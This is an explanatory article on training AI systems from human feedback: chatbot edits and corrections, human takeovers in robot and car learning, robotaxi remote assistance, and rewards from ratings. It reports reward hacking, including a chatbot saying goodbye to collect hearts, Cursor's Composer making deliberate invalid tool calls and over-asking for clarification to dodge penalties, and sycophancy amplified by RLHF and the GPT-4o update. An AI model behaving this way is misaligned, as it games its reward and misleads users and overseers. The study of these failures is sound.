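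As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better with strong users' edits, at least on summaries. DPO did well on emails, but in one case it made summaries worse than no training did, and models trained with it tended to produce repetitive text. Combining both goals in one loss gave by far the best summaries, but hardly helped with emails when the edits came from weak users.

The switching method keeps all three trained models. It mostly uses the one whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, and occasionally tries the others. It never came first in the table, but was never far behind the best method. The single combined loss had almost the same worst-case gap, so switching wasn't clearly better. The main trends held when a different language model simulated the user.

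Misra and colleagues didn't run the cost-based method, because it was hard to implement. Their users were simulated and followed a fixed list of preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about edits that contain mistakes or facts the model couldn't have known.

### The dispute over corrections in conversation

Chatbot users often reply to a bad answer instead of editing it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts replies that contain feedback into five categories: praising the answer, saying that it is wrong, saying what it should have been, asking for missing information, and rephrasing the request.

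A rephrased request is easy to overlook because it contains no complaint. Suppose a customer asks about water damage, gets an answer about burst pipes, and then asks, "Does my policy pay if water comes up through the cellar floor?" The new wording suggests that the first answer missed the point and shows what the customer meant, though the customer might instead be asking a separate question. It doesn't show whether the statements about burst pipes were wrong.

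Feedback of this kind is common. Liu and colleagues labeled conversations by hand and found it in the user's second message in 43 of 74 conversations from a site where people compare chatbots, and in 30 of 34 from a free chat service. A language model used to detect the feedback automatically found only 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

One study tested whether negative feedback is useful for training by having a stronger model write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. The model saw the old answer and the complaint when writing one version, and only the request when writing the other. A scoring model preferred the version based on feedback 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, and 19% of the time when it couldn't.

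Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on each set of new answers. Using the feedback improved results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it made results worse in all four, with the largest drop from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they offer is that this training teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is harmful when a request already says exactly what the user wants. They concluded that the feedback was a noisy signal for training.

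Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute this, arguing that the feedback helps but automatic judges fail to detect the improvement. Besides the planted errors, they tested 1,000 cases from real conversations. With feedback, the share of issues resolved rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. They then selected the cases in which only the answer written with feedback resolved the issue. A strong AI judge, given the request and both answers but not the feedback, preferred the fixed answer in only 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

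They suggest that a model has trouble recognizing a correction it couldn't have made itself. To test this, they had the large model judge pairs of answers from the small one. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also contained more changes to tone and formatting, which the judge tended to favor. A judge without the policy's definition of "flood" could likewise choose a well-written letter that wrongly refuses the claim.

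The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it appears from these percentages, because another AI model decided which issues had been resolved. Its judgments agreed only weakly with human labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The model also judged answers by whether they addressed the feedback, which favors answers written with access to the feedback, even when the user was mistaken.

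Although kappa was 0.81 on the planted errors, the judge chose the fixed answer in only 54.6% of the large model's decisive cases. The judge therefore seems to overlook corrections, but how often it does so in ordinary conversations is uncertain.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model revise the same flawed answer with and without feedback. In Liu and colleagues' test, the version without feedback was a fresh answer, so it couldn't inherit faults from the old one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed feedback that suited only one user. Their experiment involved no retraining, so it can't explain why the trained models did worse on WildBench. An AI model graded the WildBench answers too, so biased grading may account for part of that drop.

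### Retraining on what users say next

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did retrain models on real conversations, using a method that needs no rewritten answers. The software calculates the probability of each token in the original answer twice, once as the model wrote it and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for token i is

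Aᵢ = log[ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ],

where x is the conversation so far, yᵢ is the token and o is the user's next message. In one of their examples, a user asks for "YES" or "NO" and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user then complains: "I said YES or NO only." If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 60% to 3%, the signal is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3, and training makes the comma less likely. When the next message is about something else, the two probabilities barely differ and the model hardly changes.

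The table shows scores for two models before and after training on about 14,000 conversations. The larger model, with eight billion weights, was trained once on conversations selected because they contained feedback and once on a random sample.

| Test | 8B, before | 8B, selected | 8B, random | 4B, before | 4B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
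| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Most gains were modest and a few scores fell slightly, but the results show that retraining a model with users' replies can improve it. The effect depends heavily on how the developer uses the replies. When Kleine Buening and colleagues just trained the smaller model to imitate the chatbot answers in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score dropped from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those answers came from older models, and users had often been dissatisfied with them.

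Results from simulated users are probably too optimistic for this kind of training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, checked whether feedback was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a problem. They found feedback that met all four conditions in 97.0% of simulated tasks but only 50.4% of real ones.

### Corrections that suit only one user

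A correction that suits the person who makes it may not suit other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is now the right answer for that user, but a model that learned to make every pasta recipe vegan would be worse for most people. They used a model to classify whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question, and it classified 47.9% of the feedback that way. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications.

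Li and colleagues apply a stricter test to each part of a message. A part counts as a fix if every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, and as an optional refinement if it only selects among valid answers. In real conversations, one model classified 19.4% of the parts as fixes, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as unusable, for example because they were vague or made a new request.

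They then trained two small sets of additional weights. The first learned from the fixes and changed how the model answered by default. The second learned from the refinements to read a request and the finished answer, then either leave the answer alone or suggest a change. Using both kinds of feedback to train the default behavior instead lowered scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval by about two percentage points. Training the second set only on cases that needed a change lowered the IFEval score much more, from 69.7% to 57.6%, probably because it then altered answers that already followed the instructions.

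Experts don't always agree on which corrections are personal. In the study of medical notes, three nurse practitioners all agreed on only 16 of 25 edits, and the automatic classifier matched their majority view on 13. Two of the three models came closer to the doctors' summaries when edits classified as personal stayed in the training data, so some of those edits must have been more widely useful.

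At the insurer, a change from "Dear Ms Berg" to "Hello Anna" may suit only one employee or one customer. The groundwater correction applies to everyone with the same policy terms but would be wrong for a customer whose policy excludes groundwater, so the training example has to include the policy. If several employees make the same change independently, that is some evidence that it applies widely, though they may share a habit or a mistake.

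### Mistaken and malicious corrections

If a model is usually right, many of the complaints about its answers can be wrong, even if users rarely dispute a right answer. Suppose an insurer's chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 940 are right. If customers dispute 5% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, they dispute 47 right answers and 48 wrong ones. Training on all these complaints would teach the model something false about half the time. The insurer can check complaints about cover against the policy before training on them, which is easier than judging them by how confident the customer sounds.

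Some users want the model to behave badly. Liu and colleagues found that people sometimes praised a chatbot for answering harmful requests it should have refused. Training the chatbot to repeat whatever earned praise would weaken its safeguards.

Kleine Buening and colleagues say that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. In their tests with simulated users, a model adapted to one user's preferred style within about 50 exchanges and quickly reversed what it had learned when the user began asking for the opposite. This adaptability is useful in a personal assistant, but in a model that many people share, a few persistent users could change the answers everyone else gets unless the developer limits how much each account contributes and tests the new version before release.

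## Taking over control of a robot or vehicle

A takeover happens in the middle of a chain of actions, unlike an edit to a finished letter. When a safety driver steers a drifting car back into its lane, the driver replaces a few of the model's actions and also changes which situations the model encounters next. A second later, the car is in its lane instead of at the edge of a ditch, so no one can tell from the log whether it would have recovered by itself.

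### How small errors grow

The simplest way to teach a robot a task is behavior cloning, which means recording a person doing the task and training a model to copy the person's action in each recorded situation. A careful driver's recordings contain hardly any moments when the car is half out of its lane. A small steering error therefore puts the model in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make another error and move even further from that data.

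Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a worst-case limit for this effect. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the model picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the person met. Then

model's cost ≤ person's cost + T²ε.

T is squared because a mistake can happen at any step and can spoil all the steps after it. On a drive of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1% per step, a car that never recovers from its first mistake will spend about 4.9 steps off course on average, and the formula's upper limit is 10. If the car recovers immediately from every mistake, the average is 0.1. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises these averages to about 18.8 and 0.2.

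### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to supply the missing situations:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and a program trains a first model on the recordings.
2. The model controls the robot, sometimes with the person choosing a share of the actions, and the software records every situation the robot reaches.
3. The person labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
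4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new model on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the version that does best in a test.

The training set now includes cars that are half out of their lane, along with the steering that brings them back. With enough rounds and data, the limit becomes

model's cost ≤ person's cost + uTε + a constant.

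Here ε is the lowest average error rate a single model could achieve across the situations reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if an expert takes over right afterward. If an expert can bring the car back within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows roughly as Tε. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over behavior cloning disappears. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that these limits don't guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

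Later theory has narrowed the gap between the two methods in some settings and widened it in others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies behavior cloning that maximizes the log probability of the expert's actions. It assumes some model of the chosen type could copy the expert exactly. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model applies the same rule at every step, the model's performance falls short of the expert's by an amount that grows only in proportion to T. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for labels during training can't improve on that.

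*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look easy to control. If the system is unstable, no method that relies only on recorded demonstrations can rule this out. In more stable systems, sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent it. Corrections during operation therefore have the strongest theoretical support when the machine is unstable or the demonstrations all follow much the same path.

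### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is awkward for human drivers. If the model has control, the driver has to turn a steering wheel that has no effect, and if control switches back and forth, the car seems to respond late. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the driver take over whenever the car seems unsafe and keep control until it is safe again. Only the driver's actions during these stretches become labels.

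Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavior cloning on a two-lane road with parked cars about 30 meters apart. Each method started with a model trained on 10,000 labels and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the models trained with HG-DAgger left the road and hit cars less often than those trained with the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the model had control more of the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had made the driver's labels worse. They also warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognize danger and react to it.

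The robot can also request help. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that requests a takeover when several models choose different actions, which suggests an unfamiliar situation, or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. The person doesn't have to watch constantly, but the robot won't request help if the models agree on a wrong action and the estimated chance of success is too high.

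### Learning from the moment of takeover

People can often see that a robot is going wrong without knowing the best way to fix it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the decision to take over as a training signal. It gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last action before a takeover and 0 to everything else, then applies reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose actions that lead to the highest total reward. The robot thus learns to avoid takeovers. The person can be mediocre at controlling the robot, because it doesn't have to copy them. On simulated tasks, the method did two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger.

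Taking over control works best if people intervene soon after a bad action, but they often don't. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. People took over after the robot had stopped making progress for a while, but its last action before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. Tests with a simulated supervisor that intervened when progress stalled ranked six training methods in the same order as tests with real people.

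When a driver takes over late, the penalty can therefore fall on the wrong step. Suppose a car makes ten steering decisions a second and begins to drift at step 20, but the driver doesn't take the wheel until step 50. Penalizing step 49 may punish a harmless action, or even a good attempt to steer back. Reinforcement learning can shift some of the penalty back to step 20, but only after training on enough drives to learn that such drifting tends to end in a takeover. Penalizing all 30 steps from 20 to 49 would punish the original mistake, but also many reasonable actions.

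Imitation has a similar problem, because the driver demonstrates how to escape from the edge of the road but not how to stay away from it. The last-moment takeover in the Uber crash is an extreme case. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured how delay affects learning, using a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert. With the same amount of takeover data, HG-DAgger had an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with moderate delays and 3,343 with long delays.

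### Why the absence of a takeover is weak evidence

Most of a robot's working time passes without a takeover, and some methods use that time as examples of good behavior. According to *MILE* (2025), two earlier methods, IWR and Sirius, train directly on the robot's own actions whenever nobody intervenes. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats a takeover as a sign that the situation or the action was bad, and the absence of one as a sign that both were good enough. With this method, a car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

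A supervisor may not take over even when the robot makes a mistake, because they are distracted, trust the robot or are waiting to see whether it recovers. Suppose a car drives 1,000 short stretches, 40 with a sudden mistake and 60 with a slow drift. The driver takes over in 36 of the sudden cases but only 6 of the drifts. If the developers label all 958 stretches without a takeover "good", 94% of those labels will be correct, but the training data will contain 54 of the 60 drifts as examples of good driving.

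Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of using takeovers by human experts in simulated traffic. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Training method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats driving well before a takeover as good (Spencer and colleagues) | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Imitates only the takeover actions (HG-DAgger) | 85% | 36% | 45% |
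| Allows for the delay | 34% | 24% | 40% |

The method that treated the absence of takeovers as a sign of good driving failed every time on the highway, even though Zhu and colleagues had excluded the 30 steps before each takeover from its "good" examples. It did no worse than HG-DAgger on the other two roads, so driving without takeovers still provides some evidence.

In the third method, the expert grades each takeover afterwards, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or that nobody could prevent. The method then compares stretches of driving. If a tolerant supervisor stepped in during one stretch, and an equally or more attentive supervisor did not step in during another, the first stretch was probably worse. From many such comparisons, a second model learns to estimate how bad each action is, and the car's model learns to avoid bad actions while imitating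 the expert.

Part of the method's advantage came from extra drives that nobody had supervised. When Zhu and colleagues left these out, its failure rate on the highway rose to 50%. When they used rough grades instead of the expert's own, the failure rate was 58%, still lower than that of the other two methods.

### Learning from the person's actions

The actions people take during a takeover are often poor demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations of the same tasks. People also couldn't see the robot's plan, and some of their corrections followed a different one, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. A model that copies both approaches may mix them.

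*ROVE* (2026) reports that takeovers of humanoid robots are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong, because a person has to control a whole body and two hands at once. Even in a good correction, only some parts of the movement may need to be exact. When placing a cup on a shelf, for example, a person has to get the height right but can approach from several angles. *BEE* (2026) therefore keeps the robot close to the corrections in the directions of movement where people were consistent, and gives it more freedom in the others.

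Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints about what to try. Their method gives the person's actions a small bonus, which encourages the robot to explore similar ones, while the reward for completing the task decides what it keeps. The bonus could backfire. Reinforcement learning normally passes part of a reward back to earlier steps, so the robot could learn to get stuck in order to reach the takeover and its bonus. To prevent this, the method keeps two estimates of how good each action is:

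task estimate = task reward + γ × task estimate of the next step

exploration estimate = task reward + bonus + γ × task estimate of the next step.

The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot learns to choose actions with a high exploration estimate. Both formulas use the task estimate to predict later rewards, so the bonus affects only the takeover and not the steps that led to it. When the researchers merged the two estimates, performance fell as the bonus increased.

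### Results on real robots

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practices while a person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. The robot receives a reward when a classifier detects from camera images that the task is complete. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and takeovers, and the other half comes from the robot's practice, which also includes the takeovers.

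The table compares this with HG-DAgger, which had the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

| Task | Hours of training | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
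| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |

The robots also worked faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for those trained by imitation. Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be up to about 3%, which would be high for a production line.

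To see what the takeovers contributed, the researchers trained robots with 200 demonstrations but no takeovers. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task. It was still 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a fast movement that is hard to interrupt. Luo, Xu and colleagues also advise against long takeovers that finish the task, because early in training these make the robot's situation look more promising than it is.

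Physical Intelligence uses takeovers to train a much larger model, which converts camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train it in rounds. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an expert taking over, and a person records whether it succeeded. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 40 steps, and ten steps later predicts 20, the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction, and the software marks the action as "positive". If it instead predicts 45, the robot is 15 steps behind, and the mark is "negative". The main model trains on both kinds of action, along with their marks, and developers can then ask it for "positive" actions.

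The software marks every takeover action as positive, whatever the prediction. This assumes that experts always make good corrections. The findings of Teegavarapu and colleagues contradict that assumption, although their participants may have been less skilled than Physical Intelligence's operators. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that takeovers vary in quality and don't improve subtle aspects of performance such as speed. They use takeovers to fix large mistakes and leave the rest to the robot's own practice.

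Each of two rounds of cardboard box assembly used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with takeovers. The robot then completed twice as many boxes per hour, and it folded and labeled about 90% of boxes within the ten-minute limit. Two rounds of folding T-shirts and shorts without takeovers raised output by 50%. In another test without takeovers, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. The robot can therefore improve without takeovers, and the box experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the 600 unaided attempts in each round.

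Teegavarapu and colleagues tested their method on a similar model with two robot arms, comparing it with a method that combined imitation of the takeovers with reinforcement learning. Their method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for the other method. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3. It also needed fewer takeovers. On simpler tasks with one arm, HIL-SERL's approach failed to learn within the same limited practice time, so its perfect scores may depend on having enough time.

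### Driver takeovers and remote assistance

These experiments used trained operators whose job was to teach. An ordinary driver may take over because the car is about to make a mistake, because it is too cautious, or because they want to stop for coffee. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) rejects interactive imitation because it works well only if people intervene consistently. The study does adopt the idea from Spencer and colleagues that the bad stretch begins shortly before the takeover and ends shortly before the driver hands back control, so it includes the driver's first movements.

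A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel relies on remote staff, who usually advise the car instead of driving it. In Baum and Laux's terms, a safety driver is "on the loop", while a remote worker is "in the loop" if the car can't continue without an answer.

| | Driver or safety driver | Remote adviser | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually starts it | The person | The car | The company's staff, as a last resort |
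| What the person does | Steers and brakes | Approves or clarifies a plan | Moves the car slowly |
| What a model could learn | When the driving seemed wrong, and one way to recover | Which option was right in a confusing situation | How to get out of an awkward position |
| What is easily missed | The reason, and the step that caused the problem | Mistakes the car didn't notice | How to avoid getting into that position |

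Waymo, which operates robotaxis in the United States, had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The typical one-way delay between car and agent is 150 milliseconds for American centers and 250 for those abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 to 7 meters during the round trip, and farther while the agent reacts. This matters little when the agent is advising a waiting car, but it would make remote steering in traffic difficult.

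Waymo says its agents don't steer or drive the cars. Only its American event response team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told Senator Edward Markey that its staff occasionally drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph, according to techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026). Waymo's equivalent is a prompt that moves the car at 2 mph.

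Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Aurora. Companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, which Markey called a "stunning lack of transparency". Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the cars need less help over time. The published figures on staffing and delays also don't show which interventions the companies save or whether they train on them.

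To learn from remote advice, a company would have to save what the car's sensors recorded, the options the car offered, the agent's answer and what happened next. It needs the outcome because the advice can be wrong. Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office reports that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. If a car follows a mistaken instruction and the company saves only the agent's answer, training on that answer would teach later versions to make the same mistake without asking.

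## Using ratings and acceptances as a reward

Companies can train chatbots and coding tools much as RLIF trains robots, by using people's reactions as a reward. Software turns a rating, an accepted suggestion or an annoyed reply into a number, and reinforcement learning makes outputs that get high numbers more likely. The number doesn't show why a person liked an output, so the model can also learn to get high numbers in ways nobody intended.

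### From a click to a number

A thumbs-up is an explicit rating because people click it to judge an answer. People keep code for their own reasons, but the software treats this as a judgment too, which makes it an implicit rating.

| Action | Possible reward | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 1 or −1 | The person may have liked the tone of a wrong answer |
| Accepts or rejects a code suggestion | 0.75 or −0.25 | The person may accept it and delete it a minute later |
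| Keeps an agent's edit | The share of the new code still there after a set time | Code that nobody reads stays too |
| Sends another message | A score from a language model that reads the message | The person may be annoyed about something else |

Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes the last two measures, which the company Cursor uses to compare versions of its coding agent. Cursor treats a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and a user pasting in an error report as a sign of failure.

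The rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions come from Cursor Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the choice with a simplified example. Showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the cut-off would be 50%, and the model would interrupt programmers less often.

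Answers that users don't react to are harder to score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people copy an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy that kind of answer. Suppose customers like 60% of a chatbot's answers about company policies and 60% of its small talk. They copy half of the policy answers they like but only 2% of the small talk they like. There is then a 43% chance that the customer liked an uncopied policy answer, and a 60% chance that they liked uncopied small talk. If the developer labels everything uncopied as bad, policy answers will seem to please customers 25 times as often as small talk, although customers like both equally.

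Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate whether people like an answer and another to estimate whether they are inclined to copy it. Together, the models estimate the probability that each uncopied answer is good. The correction works only if these estimates are right, which is hard to check because a log of copies doesn't show whether people disliked an uncopied answer or just weren't inclined to copy it. The tests also used simulated copying instead of real clicks.

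### Training a reward model

People rate only a small fraction of what a chatbot writes, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people choosing the better of two answers to the same request. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit

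P(people prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where x is the request and σ is the same function as in direct preference optimization. If one answer scores 0.5 higher than the other, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 62% of the time.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises

average score − λ × distance from the original model.

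The distance is again the KL divergence, and λ works like β in direct preference optimization, so a larger value keeps the model closer to the original. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ).

This step can make the model much more likely to give an answer that is only mildly preferred. Suppose a customer wrongly believes that a policy covers furniture stolen from an unlocked shed. The original model agrees with the customer 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the mistake, but agreeing scores 0.5 higher. With λ at 0.25, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, so the model agrees 65% of the time. With λ at 0.125, it agrees 93% of the time.

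In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. Sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, increases if e^(r/λ) is higher on average for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. The effect is small if the original model rarely agrees. In the shed example, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time ends up agreeing only 7% of the time. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

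A reward model can also learn from single reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot message would receive a heart. About 0.1% of messages do. The model's average predictions closely tracked the change in hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. Meta then trained new versions on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying the weight on predicted hearts, and tested them on users.

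| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye to people who hadn't finished, sometimes in message after message. For every 100,000 messages, it received about 28 more hearts and said goodbye about 2,080 more times. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* also reports that the reward model gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

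When feedback is scarce, training can also apply one person's comments to many attempts. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), the software saves the state of the user's workspace before an agent starts a task. After the user comments on the result, a model turns the comments into scoring criteria. The agent then repeats the task several times in copies of the workspace, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. If the user's comment was mistaken, though, the mistake affects how every attempt is scored.

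### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its coding agent, on what users do with it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. A training run uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
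4. Cursor tests the new version, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks that Cursor took from its own engineers' sessions.
5. If the new version isn't significantly worse on the tests, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

The cycle is fast because of the training method. For each recorded output, a policy gradient method changes the weights in proportion to

reward × gradient of log π(output | situation),

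where π is the model's probability of producing that output. A positive reward makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Averaged over many outputs, this points the way to a higher reward only if the current model produced them. After an update, the old records describe a model that no longer exists, so Cursor releases the new version to get fresh ones.

In a live comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users waited 10.3% less for a response. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the user responses that Composer learns from, so they could improve if the model became better at pleasing users without writing better code.

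Cursor's Composer model learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. One was to deliberately make invalid tool calls, such as malformed requests to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an average reward of −0.6, so an invalid call that earns 0 is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

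The second problem was that Composer learned to ask the user for clarification instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is right when a request is unclear, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

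Both problems came from an option that carried no penalty. Cursor Tab also has one, because showing nothing earns 0, but that option is useful because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug still has the bug if the agent avoids the task.

### Fewer suggestions and higher acceptance rates

Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its training cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described it. GitHub updates a similar model for its coding assistant, Copilot, much more slowly. GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes releases in April, May and November.

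GitHub first trained its model on finished code changes that programmers had submitted for review. The model became too cautious and often suggested nothing, because finished changes don't show the intermediate steps. GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited code and fine-tuned the model on those recordings. For reinforcement learning, it used a large language model to grade suggestions. GitHub uses users' acceptances to help decide which version to release, rather than as a reward. Over the summer, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the May version.

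The table shows how each new model compared with the one before it. The last column is the product of the changes in the other two, assuming both are relative changes and the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1.1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
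| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

In three of the four releases, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the acceptance rate rose because they saw fewer unwanted ones. That helps programmers who are trying to concentrate. But a company could also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only obvious edits, so it should track the total number of accepted suggestions too.

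### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

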